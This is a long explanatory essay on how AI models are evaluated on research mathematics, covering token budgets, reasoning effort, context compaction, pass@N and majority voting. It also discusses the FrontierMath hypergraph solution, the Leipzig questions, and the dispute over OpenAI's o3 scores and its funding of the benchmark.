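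A proper test of encouragement would run the same model many times with and without the encouraging sentence, keeping the budget and number of continuations the same. If encouragement raised the chance of success from 20% to 40%, a tester would need about 80 runs of each kind to detect the difference reliably. That many runs would be affordable for competition problems but very expensive when each run uses dozens of agents.

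Conversations with experts are even harder to interpret. Etingof (2026), in *Use of AI in mathematical research*, advises young mathematicians to study a model's output, point out mistakes and repeat, because one pass is usually not enough for a difficult question. He also suggests telling the model one's own ideas and asking which are most promising. This is sensible advice for research, but with each correction the mathematician tells the model where its argument fails, so after several rounds it is hard to say how much of the result the model could have found alone.

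### The hypergraph problem

The first solution on FrontierMath: Open Problems is unusually informative because Epoch later tested whether models could find it without the people whose prompts had produced it. Will Brian, a mathematician at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, contributed the problem, which grew out of his 2019 paper with Paul Larson. Brian estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried to solve it, and that an expert would need one to three months to do so.

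A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points. H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point belongs to at least one group and, whichever groups you choose, at most n points lie in exactly one of them. For example, with the points 1, 2 and 3 and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, choosing either group alone gives two such points. Choosing both also gives two, points 1 and 3, because point 2 lies in both groups. The count never exceeds two, so H(2) is at least 3.

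Brian and Larson had a recursive construction that gives a lower bound on H(n) for every n. It starts with k(1) = 1 and continues with

k(n) = ⌊n/2⌋ + k(⌊n/2⌋) + k(⌊(n+1)/2⌋),

where the brackets mean rounding down. For n = 20 it gives 60 points. The task was to beat this bound by a constant factor, from n = 15 at the latest, with a program that constructs the hypergraph for any n.

Earlier models had failed. An archived version of Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* lists GPT-5.2 Pro as unsuccessful on the full problem and even on a warm-up that asked for 64 points at n = 20, a result mathematicians already knew how to achieve. Gemini 3 Deep Think had also failed on the full problem. Garry's List, a website, reported that GPT-5.4 Pro itself had solved none of the open problems in an earlier evaluation.

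Then Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who had also obtained the solution to Erdős problem 728, got GPT-5.4 Pro to produce a solution. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, about a different result, describes Price as a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics. Neither he nor Barreto fits the usual picture of an expert guiding a model to a proof in their own field. Brian confirmed the solution. He had wondered whether the model's approach was possible but had expected it to be hard to work out, and he said that it removed an inefficiency in the earlier construction. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* adds that another user, Geby Jaff, obtained a solution shortly afterwards.

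One reader commented under that announcement that this was "Clever Hans territory". Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from the people around it. The worry is reasonable in general, because users who keep rejecting wrong answers and steering the model towards promising ones may supply the insight without noticing.

To replicate the result, Epoch AI gave other models the same written problem statement in its standard scaffold, with no human guidance, and ran each model four times. GPT-5.4 solved the problem twice, Gemini 3.1 Pro twice and Claude Opus 4.6 once. These models came out before the solution did, so they could not have memorised it. They could already find such a construction without a special prompt or a skilled user.

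The older models GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking each failed to solve it in four attempts. This is weak evidence about any one model, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time still fails four times in a row 32% of the time. But together the newer models succeeded in 5 of 12 attempts and the older ones in 0 of 12. If both groups were equally able, a difference this large would arise only about 4% of the time. The newer models probably had an ability that the older ones lacked or showed much more rarely.

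At these success rates, GPT-5.4 Pro could easily have failed on this problem by chance in Epoch's earlier evaluation, so Barreto and Price may have succeeded without a better prompt than Epoch's.

The standard prompt also contained human insight. Brian had chosen a question worth asking and turned it into a task a program can check. The prompt included the bound to beat and the goal of beating it by a constant factor, which suggests that this is possible. Brian had estimated a 95–99% chance that the problem was solvable. A model working on the original research question would have needed to find this target itself.

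Epoch also did not check whether the three models could prove that their constructions work for every n, something GPT-5.4 Pro attempted in its write-up. In July 2026, Epoch removed the problem from the benchmark because it judged the problem not notable enough, regardless of the merits of the AI solution.

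## Thinking time, token budgets and context length

A model with a good prompt can still fail because of limits on how much it can reason or read. There are three such limits, and reports often confuse them. Reasoning effort applies to each reply, the token budget to the whole attempt, and the context window to what the model can read at one time.

An experiment from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how thinking time, token budgets and context length interact. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models at high reasoning effort, with at most 16,000 tokens of reasoning per reply. On FrontierMath problems, each attempt could use up to 10 million tokens in total, enough to fill a model's context window many times. The smallest window held 200,000 tokens, so the scaffold summarised a model's earlier work whenever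 the conversation passed 130,000.

### What counts towards a token limit

Suppose each turn of an agent's loop adds 5,000 tokens to the conversation. If the scaffold counts every token once, a limit of 1,000,000 allows 200 turns. But the model reads the whole conversation again at every turn, and if the scaffold counts that reading too, the total after n turns is

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 5,000 × n(n + 1)/2.

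The total is 950,000 tokens after 19 turns and would be 1,050,000 after a 20th, so the same limit now allows 19 turns instead of 200.

FrontierMath almost certainly uses the stricter rule, because Epoch AI's prompt tells the model that both input and output tokens count. Epoch also builds its scaffold on Inspect, AISI's open-source testing framework. According to AISI's *Setting Limits*, part of Inspect's documentation, a token limit covers all tokens by default, so growth in the conversation affects the count unless the tester chooses to limit output alone. In the example, the model would have to submit after 16 turns, because Epoch forces an answer once the count reaches 660,000 tokens.

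For FrontierMath: Open Problems, by contrast, Epoch AI allows a million output tokens, which in the example means at least 200 turns. This is about ten times as much work as the other benchmark allows, although both have a "one-million-token budget".

A token limit is also a poor guide to cost. In the 19-turn run, 90% of the tokens come from rereading, but developers charge much less for text they have recently processed and stored. Rereading would make up only about a quarter of the bill at the example prices for one Claude model in AISI's documentation. A spending cap therefore restricts long conversations much less than a token limit that counts all tokens equally.

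### Epoch's tenfold increase

On 13 November 2025, Epoch AI raised the FrontierMath token limit from 100,000 to 1,000,000 because models were exceeding it more and more often. Under the stricter counting rule, a model that adds 5,000 new tokens per turn now gets 19 turns instead of 5, so a tenfold increase in the limit gives it less than four times as many turns.

Epoch AI had tried the larger budget on GPT-5 a month earlier. At medium reasoning effort under the old limit, GPT-5 scored 25% on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1-3 and exceeded the limit on 3% of them. With ten times the budget, it scored 29% and never reached the limit.

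Some of those four points could be luck. A better way to judge this is by how much GPT-5's score varies between identical runs. The standard error Epoch usually gives for scores on this set, two or three points, would make the difference look like noise, but it includes variation from the choice of problems, which were the same in both runs.

Epoch's 32 later runs of GPT-5 make it possible to estimate this. If the model solves a problem with probability p, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p), which is also the variance of a single attempt. In Epoch's runs, a second attempt raised the share of problems solved by 5.4 percentage points. The variance in the number solved is therefore about 290 × 0.054, or 16, and the standard deviation is about 4 problems, or 1.4 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.9 points, so chance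 alone would produce a gap of four points or more in either direction about 4% of the time.

The larger budget probably helped, but the runs that exceeded the old limit can't account for the whole gain, because they cover only about nine problems and the gap is about twelve. GPT-5 is also unlikely to have solved all nine, since models tend to run longest on problems they can't solve. The old limit may have affected other runs too, for example if Epoch forced an early answer at two-thirds of the limit, as it does now, or if GPT-5 shortened its work to fit the limit. I wouldn't assign exact shares to these causes, but a real gain of one or two points plus some luck fits the numbers well.

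GPT-5 scored 27% at high reasoning effort with the old limit, two percentage points more than at medium effort. A difference that small could easily be chance. The comparison may also understate the value of thinking longer, because a model that writes more at each step reaches a tight limit sooner.

### From one million tokens to ten million

McFadyen and colleagues raised the FrontierMath budget a further tenfold, from 1 million to 10 million tokens. Scores rose by an average of 11.7 points across the six models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The two oldest models stopped improving earlier, while the later ones generally kept improving at larger budgets.

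The size of the gain is very uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues report it as 11.7 ± 11.0 points on only the 12 public problems, so the average gain is about one and a half problems. The newer models may also have seen some of these problems in training. The marking was also more generous than Epoch's, because a model could submit repeatedly and a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct.

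Few runs used all 10 million tokens. When models received feedback on whether each answer was right, 65% of runs ended with a correct answer and only 5% ran out of tokens. The other 30% ended because the model submitted essentially the same wrong answer three times in a row, even though the scaffold had prompted it to try a substantially different approach. A larger budget would probably have helped little in those runs.

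Outside mathematics, larger budgets can matter more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that in cybersecurity and software engineering, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. An hour of human work takes millions of tokens, and a week's work takes billions. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 under Epoch's limit of one million tokens, although the same pattern would put most FrontierMath problems, which take researchers hours or days, above that limit. A likely reason is that a mathematician may spend days looking for an argument that takes only a few pages to write down, and a model that finds the right approach early can skip most of the search. AISI also cautions that the pattern may differ in fields where work is easier to compress.

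### What more money buys on open conjectures

OEIS Open, the benchmark of conjectures about whole-number sequences, limits spending instead of tokens. Adamczewski recorded how much each run had cost when it resolved a conjecture, then plotted the share of conjectures resolved against spending. That share rose by about ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending, with no clear plateau at $200 per conjecture, the highest cap he tried.

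Each gain on such a curve costs more than the last. Doubling the budget adds about three percentage points, whether from $10 to $20 or from $100 to $200. If the trend continued, a model that resolves 44% of the conjectures at $200 per conjecture would need about $2,000 per conjecture to reach 54%.

Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of the 100 conjectures in the smaller version of the benchmark with a $200 cap. At least six of these cost more than $50 each. The most expensive, at $130, was a 2023 conjecture by Peter Bala about the remainders of certain ratios of factorials. If only resolutions costing $50 or less counted, Fable 5 would score at most 38%.

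That reading is imperfect because the agents could take their budget into account. An agent with $200 can explore several approaches before committing to one, whereas an agent with $50 might have started on the most promising proof at once. The curve from a $200 run may therefore underestimate what an actual $50 run would achieve. To find out, a tester has to rerun the model with the smaller cap.

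Adamczewski expects the best current models to resolve about 216 of the full set of 492 conjectures at $200 each, compared with the 147 that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved at $50 each. That is a rise of 14 percentage points, and the fourfold increase in spending should account for about six of them. The rest comes from using a newer model, or from chance in the sample of 100 conjectures, where each score has a standard error of about five points.

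### Reasoning effort

The clearest evidence on reasoning effort comes from *AutoformBench*, whose researchers ran four models on all 341 Lean tasks at two settings each.

| Model | Higher setting | Tasks solved | Lower setting | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | xhigh | 201 | medium | 114 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | high | 179 | medium | 136 |
| Claude Opus 5 | max | 211 | high | 204 |
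| Claude Fable 5 | max | 181 | high | 181 |

GPT-5.6 Sol lost 87 tasks. Chance could not explain a loss that large, because the model solved 43 or 44 of the same 72 tasks in each of three identical runs. Someone who tested Sol only at medium effort would have ranked it well below Gemini at high effort, even though Sol is the better model at its higher setting.

The table doesn't show that the Claude models are less sensitive to reasoning effort. Their effort setting went down only from "max" to "high", while the setting for the other two went down to "medium", and each developer defines these labels differently. Perhaps "high" already gives a Claude model all the thinking time it can use on these tasks.

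More thinking per reply does not always help. McFadyen and colleagues set a limit of 16,000 reasoning tokens because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many subjects, reportedly peaks at that number.

### Working past the context window

A long proof attempt can outgrow the context window even when the model has plenty of budget left. The usual remedy is compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. In *AutoformBench*, the model writes this summary itself, covering its key findings, decisions and remaining work.

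The summary loses detail, but the Lean files stay intact. The model can reopen a file and recompile a lemma it has already proved. The files act as persistent memory, a store of information that outlasts the context window. A model that works only in prose has to rely on its summary or notes, and an error in them can carry over into everything that follows.

The table shows how many tasks each model solved before its first compaction and by the end.

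| Model | Before first compaction | Final | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 281 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 200 | 211 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 176 | 201 | 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 181 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79 | 180 | 101 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 96 | 179 | 83 |
| Kimi K3 | 79 | 165 | 86 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 106 | 152 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 150 | 0 |

Without compaction, DeepSeek would have looked about half as strong as Opus 4.8, but with it, DeepSeek solved 30 more tasks than Opus 4.8. These gains probably overstate somewhat what compaction adds, because a model that knew it had only one window might have worked more concisely. Models can also gain nothing from compaction for different reasons. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every task that any model solved, and did so within one window, while Opus 4.8 failed on 191 tasks and never solved one after a compaction.

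Compaction can save tokens as well as context space. Under the stricter counting rule, with 5,000 new tokens per turn, a budget of 10 million tokens allows 62 turns if the conversation keeps growing. If the scaffold compacts the conversation at 130,000 tokens, the model has less to reread, and the same budget allows about 140 turns.

Subagents are another way to work around the limit of the context window. The main agent gives a subagent a limited task, such as proving one lemma, and the subagent works in its own context window. If it uses 40,000 tokens and returns a 500-token proof, only those 500 tokens enter the main conversation. But the subagent has only the information the main agent gives it. Adamczewski's models did no better with subagents and persistent memory, perhaps because his simple agent could already save notes and partial proofs in files.

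There is less evidence on whether a long context itself makes a model worse at mathematics. McFadyen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which longer runs lowered performance, but their own FrontierMath scores rose with token budgets far beyond a single context window. Their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of context length, because a larger budget also gives the model more time to think. A cleaner test would keep the total budget fixed and vary how long the conversation can grow before compaction.

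*AutoformBench* also tested models with and without access to the textbook's proof. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the proof and 200 without it, and Gemini solved 136 with it and 133 without. Neither difference is statistically significant. The textbook helped on some tasks, but on others it led the model to an argument that was hard to write in Lean, and when the model worked without the textbook, it found an easier one.

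### Why long runs often go with poor results

In the SageMath study, the model with the highest score used the fewest tokens. *AutoformBench* reports a similar pattern. On the 129 tasks that all nine models solved, GPT-6 Astra usually took the fewest turns, while Kimi K3 typically took about ten times as many as the fastest model on the same task. Astra also solved far more tasks overall.

A stronger model such as Astra needs fewer tokens than Kimi for the same proof because it finds a workable approach earlier and makes fewer errors that it has to repair. Stopping Kimi sooner would not improve it in either respect. More than half of its successes came after its first context window was full, so stopping it then would have reduced its score from 165 to 79.

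Comparing long and short runs of a single model can mislead in the same way. A run ends once the proof is complete but can go on much longer if the model doesn't find one, and hard problems take more work whether or not the model solves them. Long runs therefore fail more often, even if each additional token helps a little. To show whether more tokens help, researchers have to test the same model on the same problems with different budgets.

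A higher spending limit helps only if the model uses it. Of the 1,369 unsuccessful runs in *AutoformBench*, only 42 ended because the model had spent its $200 budget. In the other 1,327, the model stopped before reaching the limit. Astra reached the limit on 21 of the 60 tasks it failed, which is half of all such runs, so it is the model most likely to gain from a larger budget.

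## Repeated attempts and what they reveal

A tester with a larger budget can let a model work longer on one attempt or have it make new attempts, each from scratch. The answers often differ because a model chooses its words partly at random.

Repeated runs measure both a model's reliability and its reach. Reliability is how often the model succeeds, measured by its average solve rate. Reach is how many problems it can solve at all, measured by pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. A model can be strong on one and weak on the other.

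### Calculating pass@N

The obvious way to find pass@8 is to run the model eight times and count the problems it solved at least once, but the result depends on which eight runs the tester happened to get. It is better to do more runs and work out how often a random eight of them would include a success. Suppose the model solved a problem in c of n runs. Write C(n, N) for the number of ways to choose N runs out of n. Of these selections, C(n − c, N) contain only failures, so the estimate is

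pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N).

(C and c have nothing to do with the capability and cost defined earlier.)

If a model solved a problem in 4 of 32 runs, its estimated chance of solving it in a single run is 4/32, or 0.125. There are 10,518,300 ways to choose eight of the 32 runs, and 3,108,105 of them, about 30%, include none of the four successes. The model's estimated chance of solving the problem at least once in eight tries is therefore about 0.70.

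A quicker calculation treats 0.125 as the true chance of success and gives 1 − 0.875⁸, or 0.66. Its estimates are too low on average, while those from the counting formula are right on average if the runs are independent. For a whole benchmark, the tester averages the estimates over all the problems. The counting formula only works up to N = n, and it gives zero for every such N if a problem has no successes.

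### Thirty-two runs of GPT-5

Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times in October 2025, and the results show how pass@N grows with N. The table compares these runs with 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent on the same 290 problems.

| Attempts | GPT-5 | Gain from doubling (points) | ChatGPT Agent | Gain from doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – | 27% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 | 34% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 | 40% | 5.9 |
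| 8 | 43% | 3.3 | 45% | 4.8 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 | 49% | 4.0 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 | – | – |

GPT-5 was slightly ahead with one attempt and clearly behind with 16, so which model is better depends on how many attempts the user can make.

Each doubling of N raised pass@N by about one point less than the doubling before. Earlier evidence from other benchmarks had suggested that every doubling adds the same amount, which here would have meant that enough attempts eventually solve everything. Epoch extrapolated the shrinking gains and estimated that GPT-5 would level off below 50%, though it could not rule out very slow growth without a limit.

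The gains from extra attempts show how many problems there are at each level of difficulty for the model. Going from one attempt to two mostly adds problems that the model solves about half the time. Going from 16 to 32 mostly adds problems that it solves about 4% of the time, and GPT-5 evidently had few of those. Neither step helps much in estimating how many problems the model would solve once in a thousand attempts.

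Epoch then pooled these runs with all the others it had, 127 in total from several developers' models. Together they solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and 140 of the 165 problems were each solved by at least two groups. Models from different developers mostly solved the same problems, so adding another model to the pool added few new solved problems.

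Epoch estimated a ceiling for the whole pool by adding seven percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and six for further runs of everything else. The six points were a guess based on the ChatGPT Agent estimate. Epoch considered the resulting 70% generous because it assumed no overlap among the new successes. Epoch also allowed for 10% of the problems being faulty, which left about 20% that were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

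### What failures can rule out

Epoch checked the plateau by picking ten problems at random from those that no run had solved and giving GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed. This makes it unlikely that GPT-5 would have solved many of the unsolved problems with 100 more attempts, but ten problems is a small sample. If 15 of the 125 unsolved problems had been solvable this way, a random sample of ten would still have missed all 15 about a quarter of the time.

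The failures are even less informative when an AI has a very small chance of solving a problem, as a simple probability model in Epoch's notes shows. Suppose a solution needs k steps and the AI gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting them all right in one attempt is pᵏ. With ten steps and p = ½, that is 1 in 1,024. Epoch would still count such a problem as within reach, though the AI needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

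But GPT-5 had made 132 attempts at each of the ten problems, and that many attempts at a problem of this kind would all fail 88% of the time. Even if all ten problems were of this kind, the 1,000 extra attempts would all fail 38% of the time. For any one problem, 132 failures in a row are compatible with any true chance of success from zero to about 2%.

Real solutions are more complicated than this, since some steps are harder than others and a model can notice a mistake and go back. Some failures also have a different cause. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a problem that no model had solved. Its author thinks that models make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. When the problem came up in his own research, he had to prove that assumption and found that the truth was more subtle. If a model makes the same assumption every time, its chance of getting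 that step right is close to zero, and more attempts will only repeat the mistake.

Failures caused by unreliability and failures caused by a repeated assumption look identical in a table of results, but they need different remedies. A model that is merely unreliable needs more attempts or slightly more skill at each step, while a model that always makes the same assumption needs a new idea, which could come from a different model, a hint or a prompt that makes it prove its assumptions.

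### How the forecast turned out

Under the same simple model, a plateau for GPT-5 need not hold for its successors. If a successor raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, the chance of solving a ten-step problem rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 9. At p = 0.9, it is 35%. A modest improvement at each step can therefore mean that a few attempts would probably solve a problem that 132 attempts probably would not have solved before.

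Later models passed GPT-5's plateau. Epoch AI reported that in early 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1-3 in a single run. That is more than GPT-5 had managed in 32 runs, and at or above the level Epoch had estimated for GPT-5 with unlimited attempts. The two models did not use equal computing per attempt, since the Pro version uses much more than GPT-5 did at medium effort. But one answer from GPT-5.4 Pro is more useful than 32 from GPT-5, because nobody has to find the right answer among 32.

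According to Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the corrected version of Tiers 1-3 by June. This was in line with Epoch's separate projection, also cited in October, that a model would score 70% in a single run in the first half of 2026.

The 70% ceiling was for the models of October 2025, so Fable 5's score doesn't refute it. The score does show that a model released eight months later could solve most of the problems those models had left unsolved. But the jump from 57% to 87% overstates the progress because Epoch corrected the faulty problems in between, and a correct solution earns no point when the answer key is wrong, however many attempts a model makes. GPT-5's true plateau was therefore probably higher than it appeared. The 50% for GPT-5.4 Pro is cleaner evidence because it comes from the uncorrected problems.

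Epoch AI had suggested that a new model has become more reliable if it mostly solves problems that some earlier run had solved, and has gained reach if it solves many new ones. Before GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single run on Tier 4 had solved 9 of the 48 problems, and all runs together had solved 13. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15, of which 11 were among those 13 and four were new. It therefore beat the previous best run by six problems, two through reliability and four through reach. GPT-5.4 Pro then solved 18, but only one was new, so its gain was mostly in reliability. Ten runs of the ordinary GPT-5.4 together also solved 18.

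A model's first success on a problem does not always show that it has gained the ability the author wanted to test. GPT-5.4 Pro's new solution seems to have relied on a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University, judged that GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to two of his problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem by the topologist Joel Hass, he suggested a harder formulation, and the model solved that too. A harder version tests ability better than a rerun of the original problem, because a shortcut that works on one version may fail on another.

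The number of Tier 4 problems that at least one model had solved rose from 3 of 50 at the launch in July 2025 to 20 of 48 with GPT-5.4, and then to all 43 in the corrected set in September 2026. Epoch's page of sample problems had once said that some might remain unsolved by AI for decades, according to 量子位. The last problem to be solved was also Pantone's, and he said that this time GPT-6 Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

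### Reliability and reach on the Leipzig questions

The Leipzig benchmark has the most detailed record of how one model's results vary from one attempt to the next. In May 2026, the data company Surge AI ran each of three models 20 times on each of the 100 questions. The table combines several of the counts that Stump and colleagues published.

| Result | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
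|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that gave any answer | 69% | 42% | 65% |
| Runs that gave the correct answer | 52% | 20% | 15% |
| Questions correct in all 20 runs | 27 | 5 | 1 |
| Questions correct in at least 10 runs | 54 | 20 | 16 |
| Questions correct at least once | 75 | 40 | 44 |

Claude Opus 4.7 was right less often than Gemini but solved more questions at least once. Of the 44 questions it solved at least once, it answered 19 correctly in at most three of its runs. Gemini gave no answer in more than half of its runs, but about half of the answers it gave were correct. Opus 4.7 usually answered, but more than three-quarters of its answers were wrong.

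Some of the rare successes could be lucky guesses. Stump and colleagues found that several questions had only a few possible answers, despite the rule against guessable ones. If a question with five equally plausible answers stayed in the final set, a model guessing at random would have about a 99% chance of being right at least once in 20 attempts.

All three models did better on average in these runs than in the single attempts made when the questions were submitted. GPT-5.5 rose from 44% to 52%, Gemini from 15% to 20% and Opus 4.7 from 13% to 15%. Part of the rise is probably due to the organisers' limit on how many models could solve an accepted question. A question could qualify because a model failed by bad luck, and that model would tend to do better when asked again.

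After five models had each tried the questions once, 41 remained unsolved. The 20-run stage, in which three models made 20 attempts each per question, reduced that to 16. However, on four questions that one of the five models had solved on its first try, all 60 of these attempts failed.

In June, GPT-5.5 Pro solved 88 questions with three attempts at each. That is 13 more than GPT-5.5 had solved with 20 attempts at each, although the Pro model could also search the web and run code. It got 69 questions right all three times, so it was also more reliable.

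In September, the organisers tried seven newer models in nine configurations, with one attempt per question. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro each solved 91. Four questions were missed by all nine configurations, though older, weaker models had solved two of them in the 20-run stage. The older models weren't necessarily better at those two, since all nine new configurations would fail 63% of the time if each had a 5% chance of solving such a question.

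Combining different models again added little. Astra and Sol Pro together solved 95 questions, and the other seven configurations added only one more. No configuration solved a question that all the others missed.

### Finding the right answer among many

On a benchmark, the tester can use the answer key to see that one of 20 attempts was right. A mathematician working on an open question has no key, so Pass@N describes what they can achieve only if they have some other way to recognise a correct answer. For Opus 4.7 on the Leipzig questions, they would have to find 294 correct answers among 1,306.

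Majority voting doesn't require an answer key, because the user asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer. It works well only when the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time. A vote among five independent attempts is then right 68% of the time. If the model picks the right one only 40% of the time, the vote is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking once, and more attempts lower the figure further. Pass@5, the chance that at least one of five attempts is right, would be 99% in the first case and 92% in the second.

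Voting therefore makes a model more reliable on problems it already tends to get right, but it discards the rare successes that pass@N counts. On the Leipzig questions, a correct answer that appeared in at least 10 of the 20 runs would win the vote or, at worst, tie. By that measure, GPT-5.5 would get about 54 questions right by voting, compared with the 75 it solved at least once. Its voting score would be higher if its wrong answers varied a lot, because the correct answer could then win with fewer than ten votes. The corresponding figures for Opus 4.7 are 16 and 44. Voting would not help with a problem like the one whose author suspects a shared false assumption, because the models would agree on the wrong answer.

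People also can't choose a proof by simple vote, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can look entirely different. Repeated attempts are most useful when a program can test each result, as with the hypergraph construction, or when the model writes its proof in Lean. Even a success rate of 1 in 1,000 can then be worth paying for.

Repeated attempts are less useful when the check is unreliable. If 1 in 1,024 attempts succeeds, a referee that accepts every correct proof and 5% of the wrong ones passes about 51 wrong proofs for each correct one. Harder problems have lower success rates, so the referee must be stricter for an accepted proof to be likely correct.

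The third round of the First Proof project, in October 2026, shows how much it can cost to improve on a single attempt when proofs can't be checked automatically. The round gave wrong proofs negative scores, so systems had a reason not to submit uncertain answers. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra alone answered 7 of the 10 problems correctly for $36, while ProofCouncil, a scaffold that uses Astra as its base model, answered 9 for $1,888. For that money, a user could have run Astra about 52 times on each problem. For the problems Astra missed, one of the 52 proofs might well have been correct, but the user would still have had to work out which one.

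## Scores reported by developers and scores others obtained

In December 2024, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with a score of just over 25% on FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. At the end of January 2025, OpenAI reported that a smaller model, o3-mini, had solved more than 32% of the problems on the first attempt, using Python and high reasoning effort. When Epoch AI tested the released models, o3-mini scored 11% and o3 about 10%.

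OpenAI had published two scores for o3. Business Ghana points out in an article on the dispute that the lower one matched what Epoch later found. Access to Python does not explain OpenAI's higher score, because Epoch's scaffold also lets models run Python.

### Four explanations for the gap

Epoch AI suggested that the scores might differ because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more compute, or an easier set of problems. Another possible reason is that the o3 model OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one it had tested in December 2024.

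The choice of problems is the easiest explanation to check. OpenAI used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch used 290 from the completed benchmark. In Epoch's test, o3's 10% corresponds to about 29 solved problems. Even if all 29 were among the original 180, o3 would have scored only 16% on OpenAI's set. Epoch also left out ten problems it had made public. If all ten were among the 180 and o3 could solve every one, its score would rise to 22%. The same calculation for o3-mini gives 18%, or 23% with the public problems. So the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap for either model, provided that Epoch kept the original 180 largely unchanged.

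The mix of problems probably explains much less than these limits allow. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the problems in Tier 3, the hardest tier at the time, which is close to its overall score. A harder mix would therefore have lowered the score only slightly in OpenAI's set-up.

There is direct evidence that OpenAI used more computing. When presenting o3, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computation on each problem. Elliot Glazer of Epoch, who saw o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run, described it as extremely long and said the model used the extra length to catch its own errors and backtrack. Epoch's old limit of 100,000 tokens per attempt may have been too low for that, although GPT-5 later gained at most four points from a higher limit.

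There is also good evidence that the released o3 was a different model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, had tested o3 before its release. It said that the public version was "a different model", tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less compute than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI confirmed that the company had optimised the released model for speed and practical use, and said that benchmark results might therefore differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse than the preview on ARC Prize's tests. This evidence is all about o3, so it doesn't explain the larger gap for o3-mini.

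A stronger scaffold is a plausible explanation but has the least evidence. OpenAI did not publish its scaffold, and Glazer said Epoch did not know what the higher scores meant. He listed extreme amounts of computing, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possibilities, and was fairly sure that the public could not get such results from the models.

At least nine points of the gap for o3-mini, and at least three for o3, must therefore come from something other than the choice of problems, and the true figures are probably much higher. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much comes from compute, the scaffold or the model, because that would require runs that change one of the three at a time, including runs of the December version of o3, which OpenAI never released.

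### Who paid for the benchmark

The high scores also attracted suspicion because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. The investor Nat Friedman had funded an earlier pilot. Epoch may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

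Epoch also needed permission to name its sponsor. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that OpenAI was involved. An Epoch contractor complained publicly in January 2025, and Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. According to Fortune, Besiroglu said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. But Epoch acknowledges that it could have told contributors all along that an AI company was the sponsor, and that it did not do so systematically.

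OpenAI has both the questions and the solutions for most of the problems. Besiroglu said the company had agreed verbally not to train on them. Critics replied that a verbal promise was hard to check, and that OpenAI could benefit without training on the problems. If a company tests many experimental models on a benchmark and develops the ones that do best, it gradually adapts its models to that benchmark.

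Epoch's safeguard was a hold-out set of 50 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu described the set as unseen by OpenAI, which was not quite accurate. Epoch was still finalising it in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced o3. The Decoder quotes Glazer as saying he believed OpenAI's report was accurate, but that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the hold-out set.

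OpenAI's access is a poor explanation for the gap between the two sets of scores. OpenAI had the solutions to at least 240 of Epoch's 290 problems, so a model that had learned the answers should have done well in Epoch's test too. This reasoning doesn't apply to the December version of o3, which Epoch could not test. The access matters more when comparing OpenAI's models with those of its competitors, which had no such access.

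### Accessible and held-out problems

Tier 4 has a stricter hold-out set of 20 problems, for which OpenAI saw neither the questions nor the solutions. If access to the other 28 problems had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on those than on the 20 held out.

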